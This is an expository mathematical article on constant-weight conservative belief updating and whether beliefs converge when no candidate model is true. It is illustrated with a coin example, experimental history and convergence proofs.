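# Does updating beliefs with a constant weight converge when no candidate model is true?

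## The updating rule, a worked example and what convergence can mean

Statisticians and economists often describe a learner who assigns probabilities to a list of possible explanations for some data and revises them as observations arrive. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise them. Conservative updating moves beliefs only part of the way towards the value that Bayes' rule gives, and its simplest version moves them the same fraction of the way every time. The question is where beliefs end up under this version after very many observations, especially when every explanation on the list is wrong.

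Beliefs updated with a constant weight converge to the true model if it is among the candidates, but they may not converge if every candidate is false. In that case, the outcome depends on the models, the source of the data and the size of the weight. Either the learner becomes certain of the model closest to the truth, or the beliefs keep moving around a weighted average of several models.

### A coin and two candidates

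A coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss, whatever came before. This is the *true distribution*, written p*, which the observations come from. The learner does not know it and considers only two *candidate models*, or candidates: A, under which heads has probability 3/4, and B, under which heads has probability 1/4. The example comes from Bervoets, Faure and Renou's *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2024), the economics paper that treats the question most directly.

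Neither A nor B is the true distribution, so this set of candidates is *misspecified*. If the coin landed heads with probability 3/4, the set would contain the true distribution. The setting is otherwise simple, with finitely many possible observations and finitely many distinct candidates. Every candidate gives every observation positive probability, so no single toss can rule a candidate out. The learner starts with positive belief in each candidate.

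A *belief* assigns a probability to each candidate, and these probabilities add up to one. With two candidates, one number is enough, because a belief of 0.5 in A leaves 0.5 for B. The learner's *forecast* for the next observation is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the beliefs. Here the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 1/2.

Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability the candidate gave to the outcome, then divides by the probability the forecast gave to it. For A, the resulting *Bayesian posterior* is 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.75. After tails, it would have been 0.25.

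The *constant-weight rule* goes only part of the way there:

new belief = (1 − γ) × current belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

The *weight* γ is a number between 0 and 1, the same at every step. At γ = 1 the rule is Bayes' rule, and at γ = 0 the learner ignores the data. With γ = 0.1, a belief of 0.5 in A becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.525 after heads and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475 after tails. The table shows both rules applied to two heads and a tail.

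| Toss | Bayes' rule: belief in A | Bayes' rule: forecast of heads | γ = 0.1: belief in A | γ = 0.1: forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.5125 |
| heads | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5493 | 0.5247 |
| tails | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5233 | 0.5116 |

Under Bayes' rule only the number of heads and tails matters, but under the constant-weight rule their order matters as well. The effect of order is small at this weight. Starting from a belief of 0.5, heads then tails leads to 0.4994, and tails then heads leads to 0.5006. The result also depends on how the tosses are grouped. A learner who treats two heads as a single observation computes a Bayesian posterior of 0.9 and moves from 0.5 to 0.54, while a learner who updates after each toss reaches 0.5493.

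Two more definitions make "closest" precise. A *mixture* is a weighted average of candidates, so every forecast is a mixture. Half A and half B is a mixture that gives heads probability 1/2, and five parts A to one part B gives 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3. To measure distance, start from log-loss, the penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of a distribution p from the true distribution is the expected extra log-loss from forecasting with p when p* is true:

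D(p* ‖ p) = sum over observations x of p*(x) × log [ p*(x) / p(x) ]

The divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, D is 0.017 for A, 0.384 for B and 0.057 for the half-and-half mixture. A is therefore the *closest candidate*, the one with the smallest KL divergence from p*. The *closest mixture* puts weight 5/6 on A and has zero divergence. A misspecified set may thus still have the true distribution among its mixtures, as this one does. When a set does not, even its closest mixture has positive divergence.

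### Four things that "converge" can mean

The strongest meaning of convergence is certainty, where the belief in one candidate tends to 1 and the belief in every other tends to 0. Settling is weaker and requires only that the beliefs approach fixed values, such as 5/6 and 1/6. Accuracy requires the forecast to approach p*. Finally, the beliefs may keep moving forever while their long-run averages settle. For example, the share of tosses after which the belief in A lies between 0.8 and 0.9 may approach a fixed number even though the belief itself never does.

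When one candidate model is true, learning can mean becoming certain of that model, which also makes forecasts accurate. Even in this case, Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, distinguish learning the true parameter from learning to forecast, and they focus on forecasts because those matter more for people's choices.

In a misspecified set, neither A nor B is the true distribution, so a belief of 0.8 in A can't have its usual meaning of an 80 per cent probability that A is true. No division of belief between them is right or wrong as a judgement about which is true, and, as Bervoets and colleagues stress, the learner cannot identify the true distribution. The beliefs still serve as weights in a forecast, which can be exactly right even though both models are wrong, as it is when the belief in A is 5/6.

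One qualification is that a candidate is sometimes also a label for something else, such as a disease, with test results as the observations. One label can then be correct even though the learner has the wrong distribution of test results for every disease. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two states and two signals. In the actual state the signal "high" has probability 2/3, but the learner thinks it has probability 1/10 there and 9/10 in the other state. Under Bayes' rule the learner becomes certain of the wrong state. Under a version of conservative updating in which the weight shrinks over time, the belief in the correct state tends to 7/24, which is low but better than the zero it tends to under Bayes' rule. If the learner instead thinks "high" has probability 9/10 in the actual state and 1/10 in the other, Bayes' rule leads to certainty of the correct state, while under the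 shrinking weight the belief in it tends to 17/24. So which rule does better can depend on whether one cares about the label or the forecast.

In the coin example, a learner who uses Bayes' rule becomes certain of A and permanently forecasts heads with probability 3/4, which is inaccurate. This is a case of a theorem of Berk (1966) on Bayesian learning with misspecified sets of models. A learner whose weight shrinks at a suitable rate, for instance 1/n at the nth toss, ends up with a belief of 5/6 in A and an accurate forecast, without ever becoming certain of any model.

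With a constant weight γ, beliefs can settle only by becoming certain of one candidate. Each step moves the belief by γ times the gap between the Bayesian posterior and the current belief. If beliefs settle, these steps must shrink to zero, and because γ is fixed, the gap must shrink to zero after both heads and tails. That happens only if all the candidates with any belief left give each observation the same probability. Distinct candidates give different probabilities, so only one can have any belief left.

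For a related reason, updating with a constant weight never makes the forecasts converge to the true distribution p* when no candidate is true. Under the updating rule, observing x raises the forecast probability of x by γV/m, where m is the probability that the forecast gave to x and V is the variance, under the current beliefs, of the probabilities that the candidates give to x. From a belief of 0.5, for example, V is 1/16 and m is 1/2 for heads, so with γ = 0.1 the forecast rises by 0.0125, as in the table. If the forecasts converge, these jumps must shrink to zero, so V must tend to zero for every observation. The beliefs must then become certain of one candidate, and no single candidate in a misspecified set forecasts with p*. So either the beliefs become certain of one false candidate, or only their long-run averages settle.

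### Where the rule came from

The idea goes back to psychologists who compared people with Bayes' rule in the 1960s. Ward Edwards and Lawrence Phillips described one of the early experiments in a section of Edwards's *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965), a report to the US Air Force. The experimenter showed five male undergraduates at the University of Michigan ten bags, each holding 100 poker chips. Some bags were mostly red and the others mostly blue, and the students were told how many there were of each kind and what share the main colour had (60 or 70 per cent). The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 20 chips from it one at a time, putting each back. After every draw, the students stated their probabilities that the bag was mostly red and that it was mostly blue. Each student went through 24 such sequences.

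The students' estimates moved in the right direction but far too little. Where Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999, students estimated between 0.80 and 0.90. With 70 per cent bags and even starting odds, nine more chips of one colour than of the other are enough for 0.999. One student's estimates for the 70 per cent bags matched what Bayes' rule would give if the main colour made up 51 to 55 per cent of the chips. There were only five students, but four of them were very consistent, and the report's other experiments showed the same tendency.

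Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, then found in three experiments that conservatism did not depend on the starting probabilities, stayed constant as data accumulated, and weakened when each observation carried less information. Edwards's 1968 survey, republished as *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), describes changes in people's opinions as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' theorem gives.

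Bervoets and colleagues credit the general form of the constant-weight formula, in which the weight may vary, to these two publications by Phillips and Edwards and by Edwards. The credit is fair for the phenomenon but less accurate for the formula, because the 1965 report fitted the bookbag data with a different model. In that model, the student raises the likelihood ratio (the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by that under the other) to a power below one, then applies Bayes' rule. The constant-weight rule averages beliefs instead. Suppose the belief in A is already 0.9 and γ is 0.1. The constant-weight rule then has the same effect as a power of 0.07 after another head and 0.14 after a tail. A confident learner under this rule therefore discounts agreeable evidence more heavily than contrary evidence, whereas the power model discounts both equally. This difference matters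 a great deal in the long run.

The evidence that people update with a constant weight is mixed. A 2019 meta-analysis of belief-updating experiments found that people under-react more as they see more observations, which Bervoets and colleagues take as support for a weight that falls over time. This finding is hard to reconcile with the constant conservatism that Phillips and Edwards reported. It also concerns powers of the likelihood ratio and sample size, so reading it as a shrinking γ is an interpretation, though a reasonable one. The same meta-analysis found that people's beliefs after seeing signals one by one differ from their beliefs after seeing them all together, and the constant-weight rule does reproduce this difference.

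The 2022 paper *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* points out that a single estimate after a single observation cannot show whether a person gave too little weight to the evidence or started with a firmer opinion than the experimenter assumed.

Economists came to the rule by asking which patterns of choice would reveal a person who updates like this. Epstein (2006), in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*, gave axioms for a person in a three-period setting who does not follow Bayes' rule, knows it, and plans accordingly. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, extended the model to an unlimited number of periods. In this account, the person has a considered view of what a signal would mean before it arrives. Once it arrives, another reading tempts them, and they act on a compromise between the two. If the temptation is to keep the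 old belief entirely, and the considered view gets a share of 0.1 in the compromise, the result is the constant-weight rule with γ = 0.1. Epstein and colleagues also describe the rule for a learner with a set of candidates, but without an axiomatic foundation.

*Conservative Updating* (Kovach 2021) derives the averaging formula from axioms. Suppose someone prefers coal to alternative energy but concedes that alternative energy is better if climate change is occurring. Dynamic consistency, one of the two conditions that together characterise Bayes' rule for an expected-utility maximiser, requires this person to switch on learning that it is occurring. Kovach's weaker condition requires only that someone who already preferred alternative energy, and who also thinks it better if climate change is occurring, still prefer it after the news. Someone whose initial preference conflicts with the news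 may keep that preference. For an expected-utility maximiser, this condition holds exactly when the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the Bayesian posterior. The weight may differ from one piece of news to another, and Kovach needs a further axiom to make it constant.

Noor and Yang's *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats the learner as a Bayesian who suspects the source. The learner believes that a signal comes from the stated source with probability τ and otherwise from some alternative. If the alternative is pure noise, the new belief is again an average of the old belief and the Bayesian posterior, but the weight depends on the signal. Take τ = 0.1, noise that produces heads half the time, and a belief of 5/6 in A. The weight on the Bayesian posterior is about 0.13 after heads and 0.07 after tails, because the learner expects heads more often from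 the stated source than from the noise. The two weights would be equal only if the noise followed the learner's current forecast. Bervoets and colleagues state that the constant-weight rule is equivalent to Bayes' rule for someone who thinks that each observation is informative with probability γ and otherwise a random draw from their own forecast. This is a rather contrived account of distrust, since the noise would have to change whenever the learner's beliefs did.

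There is also evidence against a constant weight. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer under both hypotheses changed people's average beliefs, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio were held fixed. Under the constant-weight rule, average beliefs would not have changed.

The original papers differ on which belief the weight applies to. Here, as in Bervoets and colleagues, γ is the weight on the Bayesian posterior. Epstein and colleagues in 2010 put the weight on the old belief, as do Kovach, who calls it δ, and the 2008 theory paper, which calls it κ. The companion text to that paper, Epstein, Noor and Sandroni's *Supplementary Appendix for 'Non-Bayesian Updating'* (2008), uses γ for the weight on the old belief, so a γ of 0.9 there is a γ of 0.1 here.

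## When one candidate is true: the proof that beliefs converge

Suppose that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3. Candidate A is now the true distribution, and a learner who starts with any positive belief in A ends up certain of it, for every weight γ above zero. Some steps of the proof need a true candidate, and those steps can fail when every candidate is false.

### The theorem and its conditions

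The central result is part (a) of a 2010 theorem by Epstein and colleagues. They allow a countable list of candidates, one of which is true. The weight on the Bayesian posterior may change from step to step but never exceeds one, because a learner who overreacts can become certain of a false candidate. They prove that, under three conditions, the forecasts converge to the true distribution with probability one.

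The learner must start with a positive belief in the true candidate, because updating multiplies beliefs and a belief of zero stays at zero. The weight must also stay above some fixed positive number. The learner must choose each weight before seeing the observation it applies to. The weight may depend on earlier observations, but if it also depends on the current one, the learner can become certain of a false candidate.

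A constant γ meets both conditions on the weight, because γ is itself the positive lower bound and does not depend on any observation. The only condition left to check is that the starting belief is positive.

Convergence requires some condition on the size of the weight. Each step moves the belief in A by at most γ, so a learner with weights 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2, can never raise its belief in A from 0.5 to above 0.7. The weight doesn't need a fixed floor, however, because convergence also holds for a weight of 1/n. The result holds only with probability one, because the coin could land tails forever, which has probability zero but would make the learner certain of B.

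### The expected change in the log belief

Write b for the current belief in A and m(x) for the probability that the forecast gives to observation x. Because A is true, it gives x the probability p*(x), and the Bayesian posterior for A after x is b × p*(x)/m(x). Let R(x) = p*(x)/m(x) be the likelihood ratio of A against the forecast. The constant-weight rule then becomes

new b = b × (1 − γ + γR(x))

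and one observation changes the logarithm of the belief by

log(new b) − log b = log(1 − γ + γR(x))

The same formulas hold for a false candidate, with its own probability of x in place of p*(x).

The logarithm is concave, which means that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The expression 1 − γ + γR(x) is an average of 1 and R(x), with weights 1 − γ and γ. Since log 1 = 0,

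log(1 − γ + γR(x)) ≥ γ log R(x)

This inequality holds for every observation and, again, for a false candidate as well as a true one.

The next step is to average over the observations that the coin produces. The *drift* of the log belief is its expected change over one step under the true distribution:

drift = sum over x of p*(x) × log(1 − γ + γR(x)) ≥ γ × sum over x of p*(x) × log [ p*(x) / m(x) ] = γ D(p* ‖ m)

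The last expression is γ times the KL divergence of the forecast from the true distribution, which is never negative. So the log belief in the true candidate never falls on average, whatever the learner currently believes.

**This step needs a true candidate.** The p*(x) in front of the logarithm comes from the coin, which produces the data, but the term inside the logarithm is A's probability of x, which equals p*(x) only because A agrees with the coin. If A gave different probabilities, the sum would not be a KL divergence and could be negative. The step also requires the learner to fix the weight γ in advance, since γ comes out of the sum only if it is the same for every x.

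If the belief in A is 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5, so R is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Heads multiplies the belief by 1.1, raising it to 0.55, and tails multiplies it by 0.9, lowering it to 0.45. The drift is 0.75 × log 1.1 + 0.25 × log 0.9, or about 0.045. The KL divergence of the forecast is 0.131, so the lower bound is 0.2 × 0.131, or about 0.026. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

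| Belief in A | Forecast of heads | Drift of log belief (γ = 0.2) | Lower bound γD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.162 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0022 | 0.0012 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.000024 | 0.000013 |

The drift is positive in every row and shrinks as the forecast approaches 3/4. It reaches zero only when the forecast is exactly right.

### Why the log belief must settle

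A *sub-martingale* is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is never below its present value. The log belief in A is one, because its drift is never negative. Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem says that a sub-martingale converges to a finite limit with probability one if the expected value of its positive part stays below some fixed number. A belief cannot exceed 1, so the log belief cannot exceed zero and its positive part is always zero. The theorem therefore applies to the log belief in A. Computer-checked proofs of the theorem exist, including one in *Theory Doob_Convergence*, a file in an online archive of formal proofs.

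The proof uses a betting argument. Suppose someone can hold the log belief in A like a share, gaining when it rises and losing when it falls. They buy whenever the belief is below 0.2 and sell once it has passed 0.4, so each completed climb gains them at least log 2. We count any belief below 0.2 as 0.2, so that a last purchase that never recovers cannot produce a loss. The sequence is still a sub-martingale after this change. Because it does not fall on average while they hold nothing, their expected gain is no larger than that of someone who holds throughout. Holding throughout from a starting belief of 0.5 gains at most log 2, because the belief cannot pass 1. The expected number of climbs from below 0.2 to above 0.4 is therefore at most one, over any number of tosses and at any weight.

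The same reasoning works for any pair of levels. A sequence that never settles must climb between some pair of levels infinitely often, which has probability zero.

The log belief cannot tend to minus infinity either. Its expected value never falls below its starting value, log 0.5, and the log belief is never positive, so very negative values cannot be offset by positive ones. At any given time, the probability that the belief in A is below 0.01 is therefore at most log 2 / log 100, about 0.15. The same calculation works for any smaller threshold, and the bound shrinks to zero as the threshold does. The belief in A therefore tends to a strictly positive number. This argument uses the truth of A only to determine the sign of the drift.

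The belief itself, like its logarithm, is a sub-martingale (from 0.5, its expected next value is 0.525), and Epstein and colleagues explain their result in these terms. That is enough to show that the belief converges, but not that its limit is above zero. A sequence can rise on average and still have a good chance of ending at zero, as long as it rises enough the rest of the time. Using the logarithm rules this out, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the belief goes to zero, while its expected value never decreases.

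### Forecasts become accurate

The log belief in A starts at log b₀, where b₀ is the starting belief, and cannot pass zero. Its expected total rise is therefore at most log(1/b₀). That rise is the sum of the expected drifts, each at least γ times the expected KL divergence of the current forecast. Dividing by γ gives

expected sum over all tosses of D(p* ‖ forecast) ≤ log(1/b₀) / γ

If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite expectation, the sum is finite with probability one, so its terms tend to zero. The KL divergence of the forecast therefore tends to zero, and the forecast probability of every observation tends to its true probability. This step again relies on A being true. Because A's probabilities are p*, the quantity that tends to zero is the distance from the forecast to p*.

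With a starting belief of 0.5, the bound on expected total extra log-loss over an unlimited number of tosses is 0.69 for a Bayesian and 3.47 for a more conservative learner with γ = 0.2. The bound grows in proportion to 1/γ as the weight shrinks, but it stays finite.

The 2010 proof reaches accuracy differently. Since the log belief converges, its steps shrink to zero, so log(1 − γ + γR) tends to zero for the observation that actually occurs, and R tends to 1. With more than two possible observations, this is not enough, because it controls only the forecast probability of the observation that occurred. *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) supplies the missing step. In its model, each person in a network averages their own Bayesian posterior with their neighbours' latest beliefs. The results still hold if a person also gives weight to their own old belief,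 so the constant-weight learner is in effect a network with one person.

Their argument looks at the expected value of R. It is never below 1, and it exceeds 1 by

sum over x of [ p*(x) − m(x) ]² / m(x)

In the coin example, with a belief of 0.5 in A, this is 0.25. The proof shows that the excess must tend to zero. Since each of its terms is a squared forecasting error, every forecast probability must become correct.

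### From accurate forecasts to certainty

Accurate forecasts do not by themselves identify the true candidate. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner has three candidates: A (heads with probability 3/4), B (1/4) and C (1/2), which is true. A learner who gave A and B probability 1/2 each would assign heads its true probability on the next toss while giving C probability zero.

But such a forecast cannot stay accurate. Forecasts can converge only if V, the variance of the candidates' probabilities for an observation x, tends to zero for every x. Otherwise, V would be large for some x on infinitely many tosses. Only the observation that occurs moves the forecast, but x has the same positive probability on every toss, so it would occur on infinitely many of those tosses and keep moving the forecast.

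The variance V is the sum, over the candidates, of the belief in each one times the squared gap between its probability for x and the forecast. The forecast tends to p*, so the belief in any candidate that disagrees with p* about some observation must tend to 0. If the candidates are distinct, every candidate except the true one disagrees with p* somewhere. Beliefs add up to 1, so the belief in the true candidate tends to 1. This is the last step that needs a true candidate, because without one every candidate would disagree with p* somewhere.

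Jadbabaie and colleagues use forecasts of several observations at once to show that belief in the true candidate approaches certainty. They first prove that forecasts become accurate for any fixed number of future observations. They then choose a run of observations in roughly the true proportions, which is more probable under the true candidate than under any other. For the fair coin, one such run is heads then tails, which has probability 1/4 under C and 3/16 under both A and B. The forecast for this run can approach 1/4 only if belief in A and B approaches zero.

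Their networks also show why conservatism doesn't stop a learner from reaching the truth here. In one example, a person receives signals that reveal the truth completely but puts some weight on a neighbour who receives no information and never changes their mind. If that weight is 0.8 and the neighbour's belief in the false state is 0.5, the person's belief in it stays at 0.4 for ever. With γ = 0.2 and the same signals, a constant-weight learner's belief in the false state goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.32, then 0.256, and so on towards zero. It keeps falling because each update puts the weight of 0.8 on the learner's latest belief, not on the one they started with.

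The candidates must be distinct, as Bervoets and colleagues point out in a footnote. Suppose the learner lists the true distribution twice, as two diseases that produce the same test results, with starting beliefs of 0.3 and 0.2. Every observation multiplies both beliefs by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. They settle at 0.6 and 0.4, and the forecasts become accurate, but the learner never finds out which disease it is. No rule, including Bayes' rule, could do better with these data.

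### Merging with the truth

*Weak merging* means that the learner's probabilities become accurate for the next observation, or for any fixed number of observations. Full *merging* requires the learner's probabilities for all future events to approach the true ones uniformly, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and someone forecasts heads with probability 3/4 + 0.1/√n at the nth toss. The forecasts become accurate, but the squared errors, 0.01/n, add up to infinity. As a result, some event about the whole sequence is certain under the true distribution but has probability zero for the forecaster.

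The 2010 theorem gives weak merging. Massari's *Under-reaction* (2025) proves full merging for any finite set of candidates that includes the true one. The paper studies a market where a Bayesian trades with a constant-weight learner.

The rule doesn't specify what probability the learner gives to a whole sequence, so the result depends on a choice of how to calculate it. Suppose γ = 0.2 and the learner has a belief of 0.5 in A, with B as the only other candidate. Averaging the two candidates' probabilities of two heads gives 0.3125. Forecasting the first toss, updating on heads, forecasting the second toss and multiplying the two forecasts gives 0.5 × 0.525 = 0.2625. Under Bayes' rule, both methods give 0.3125. Massari uses the step-by-step method, which suits a learner who knows that they will process the observations one at a time.

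The proof uses the inequality log(1 − γ + γR) ≥ γ log R once more, this time adding it up along a sequence of observations instead of averaging over one toss. The left-hand sides add up to the total change in the log belief in A, which is at most log(1/b₀). The right-hand sides add up to γ times the logarithm of the sequence's probability under A divided by its probability for the learner. Rearranging gives

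learner's probability of the sequence ≥ b₀^(1/γ) × probability of the sequence under A

With b₀ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the factor is 1/32. The inequality holds for every sequence, whether or not A is true. Massari derives a similar one with the Bayesian's probability on the right-hand side. If A is true, the learner gives every event at least 1/32 of its true probability, so it never assigns zero probability to an event that has a positive chance of happening. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins (1962) then implies merging.

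For a Bayesian the factor would be 1/2, so both learners merge with the truth, but the guarantee is weaker for the conservative one. Massari describes the convergence as qualitatively as fast as under Bayes' rule, but it can take many more tosses. With γ = 0.2, once the learner is nearly certain of A, each head multiplies the small remaining belief in B by about 0.87 and each tail multiplies it by 1.4. Three heads and a tail therefore reduce it by only about 9 per cent. The belief typically takes about 100 tosses to fall from 0.01 to 0.001, against about four under Bayes' rule. With γ = 0.1 it takes about 350, because near certainty the speed is roughly proportional to the square of the weight.

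Bervoets and colleagues suggest that a learner whose weights shrink over time could reject the whole list of candidates as misspecified if its beliefs are still far from certainty after many observations. The same test makes sense for a constant weight, since a true candidate would eventually take all the belief. But convergence is slow when γ is small, so the learner would have to wait a long time before uncertainty counted as evidence against the list.

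## When no candidate is true: why the proof fails

Suppose again that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, so A and B are both false. The proof of convergence relied on the log belief in the true candidate never falling on average, but here no candidate is true. The log belief in A, the closest candidate, rises on average when the belief is low and falls on average when it is high.

### Where the drift changes sign

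Most of the earlier calculation still holds. With pA(x) for the probability that A gives to observation x, and R(x) = pA(x)/m(x), it gives

drift ≥ γ × sum over x of p*(x) × log [ pA(x) / m(x) ] = γ × [ D(p* ‖ m) − D(p* ‖ A) ]

The bracket is the forecast's KL divergence from the true distribution minus A's. When A was true, A's divergence was zero, so the bound could not be negative. Now A's divergence is 0.0174, and the bound is negative whenever the forecast is closer to the truth than A is. Bervoets and colleagues identify this as the point where the proof fails. In the coin example, the bound is negative when the forecast probability of heads is between 0.576 and 0.75, which means a belief in A above about 0.65.

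A negative lower bound does not show that the drift is negative, because a quantity that is at least −0.0008 may still be positive. The sign has to come from the exact formula, which for γ = 0.1 is

drift = 2/3 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75/m) + 1/3 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25/(1 − m))

where m is the forecast probability of heads. At a belief of 0.7, the forecast is 0.6. Heads multiplies the belief by 1.025 and tails multiplies it by 0.9625, so the drift is about +0.0037 even though the bound is negative. At a belief of 0.9, the multipliers are 1.0071 and 0.9833, and the drift is about −0.0009.

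| Belief in A | Forecast of heads | Lower bound (γ = 0.1) | Exact drift (γ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | +0.0127 | +0.0359 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.0039 | +0.0154 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | −0.0008 | +0.0037 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.0017 | +0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.0015 | −0.0009 |
| 0.95 | 0.725 | −0.0009 | −0.0007 |

The drift changes sign at a belief of about 0.825. The exact place depends on the weight γ, but it always lies between 0.65 and 5/6. Since log(1 + u) is never larger than u, the drift is at most γ(E[R] − 1). For this coin, E[R] is below 1 when the forecast lies between 2/3 and 3/4, so the log belief falls on average at every belief between 5/6 and 1, whatever the weight. It rises on average at every belief below 0.65. Under Bayes' rule the sign changes at the lower limit, 0.65, and as the weight shrinks, the change moves up towards 5/6.

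The step that relied on Doob's theorem therefore fails. The betting argument for the theorem needs a price that does not fall on average while the trader holds nothing. Here, a trader who buys the log belief in A when the belief is below 0.75 and sells when it is above 0.9 is out of the market exactly when the price tends to fall, so the argument no longer limits the number of climbs from 0.75 to 0.9. Epstein and colleagues explain that the sub-martingale property keeps beliefs from "endless random fluctuations", but that property no longer holds here.

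One might try to repair the proof by replacing the true candidate with the true mixture. Five parts A to one part B forecasts this coin exactly, which suggests tracking

5/6 × log(belief in A) + 1/6 × log(belief in B)

With γ = 0.1, this quantity rises on average by 0.0099 when the belief in A is 0.5 and by 0.0011 when it is 0.7. But it is largest when the belief is exactly 5/6, which makes the forecast correct. The next toss always moves the belief away from 5/6 and lowers the quantity, so the repair fails there. Bervoets and colleagues show that the repair still works in part, because outside any fixed neighbourhood of the closest mixture, the quantity rises on average if the weight is small enough.

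The proof can also work when every candidate is false. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9. All the learner's forecasts lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so none is closer to the truth than A, and the lower bound is never negative. The log belief in A is then a sub-martingale, as it would be if A were true, and the belief converges to a positive limit. The proof fails when some mixture of the candidates is closer to the truth than the closest candidate. With these two candidates, such a mixture exists whenever the probability of heads is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4.

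### Certainty is the only possible limit

Under a constant weight, as already explained, the steps can shrink to zero only if the learner becomes certain of one candidate. The size of the steps can also be calculated. For two candidates, the change in the belief after observation x is

new b − b = γ × b × (1 − b) × [ pA(x) − pB(x) ] / m(x)

With γ = 0.1 and a belief of 5/6, where the forecast is exactly right, heads raises the belief by 0.0104 and tails lowers it by 0.0208. Heads is twice as likely as tails, so the expected change is zero. But every flip moves the belief away from 5/6, so a zero expected change does not imply that the belief converges there.

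The formula also gives a minimum size for each step. The probabilities that A and B assign to each outcome differ by 1/2, and the forecast never gives either outcome a probability above 3/4. Each toss therefore moves the belief by at least 2/3 × γ × b × (1 − b). With γ = 0.1, that is at least 0.006 at any belief between 0.1 and 0.9. The steps cannot shrink to zero near any value strictly between 0 and 1, so the belief cannot converge to such a value, whatever the sequence of tosses.

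With more candidates or more possible observations, some observations may leave beliefs unchanged. But any two distinct candidates assign different probabilities to at least one observation. With probability one, that observation occurs infinitely often, and it keeps changing the beliefs as long as both candidates still have a share of the belief.

Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a recursive procedure for mixtures*, reach a matching condition through variance. They study the same updating formula, usually with weights that shrink over time, and note that the Bayesian posterior for a candidate has zero variance across observations only if the belief in that candidate is 0 or 1. With shrinking weights, beliefs can still settle at other values because the steps become small even when the Bayesian posterior keeps varying, but a constant weight rules this out.

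A learner who is certain of a candidate stays certain of it, however bad it is, because updating cannot raise a belief of zero. Bervoets and colleagues therefore find that the rule has several possible long-run distributions of beliefs, including one for certainty in each candidate. A learner who starts with positive belief in both candidates can approach certainty but never reaches it in a finite number of tosses. Whether beliefs approach certainty in a given candidate depends on how they behave when they are close to it.

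### Why the learner expects to become certain

There is another martingale in this problem, but it belongs to the learner's own view of the data. Suppose that each observation really came from the learner's current forecast. The expected Bayesian posterior for A would then be

sum over x of m(x) × [ b × pA(x) / m(x) ] = b × sum over x of pA(x) = b

The forecast probabilities cancel and A's probabilities add up to one, so the expected posterior equals the current belief b. The constant-weight rule averages b with the posterior, so the expected new belief is also b, whatever the weight. The beliefs therefore form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, and a bounded martingale converges with probability one.

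Fortini and Petrone use this calculation to work out what someone who adopts the updating formula implicitly assumes about the data. They trace the formula to a 1978 method by Smith and Makov for sorting observations into classes without learning whether earlier classifications were right. They show that, under the implicit assumptions, the beliefs converge. They also show that the forecast for any later observation is the same as for the next one. A learner who gives heads probability 0.7 on the next toss also gives it probability 0.7 on the toss a hundred steps later.

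By the argument above, the limit with a constant weight has to be certainty, so the learner expects to become certain of one candidate. Because the expected value of the belief never changes, the learner's probability of ending up certain of A equals its current belief in A. A learner with a belief of 0.9 in A gives probability 0.9 to becoming certain of A and 0.1 to becoming certain of B.

For a Bayesian, this expectation amounts to assuming that someone picked A or B at random at the start and that every toss comes from the chosen one. With a smaller weight, it amounts to assuming a coin whose bias moves with the learner's belief. At a belief of 0.9 and γ = 0.1, this imagined coin lands heads with probability 0.7. After heads, the belief rises to 0.9064 and the probability of heads to 0.7032. After tails, they fall to 0.885 and 0.6925. Each outcome makes the same outcome slightly more likely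 next time, so the imagined coin would eventually drift to one extreme and stay there.

The real coin lands heads with probability 2/3 whatever the learner believes. At a belief of 0.9, the learner expects the next belief to average 0.9, but the true average is 0.8993. At a belief of 0.7, the true average is 0.7029. The average change per toss is small, but it is always towards 5/6, so it adds up over many tosses. The learner's expectation is exactly right only at a belief of 5/6, and the next toss moves the belief away from there.

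The learner may take a long time to notice that anything is wrong, because it doesn't expect to become certain quickly. Its belief is a martingale under its own predictions, so the expected squared distance from the starting belief equals the sum of the expected squared steps. With γ = 0.1 and a starting belief of 0.5, the first step has size 0.025, and no later step has a larger expected square. Certainty in either candidate is at a squared distance of 0.25 from the start, which is 400 times 0.025². After 200 tosses, the learner therefore expects a squared distance of at most half of what certainty requires.

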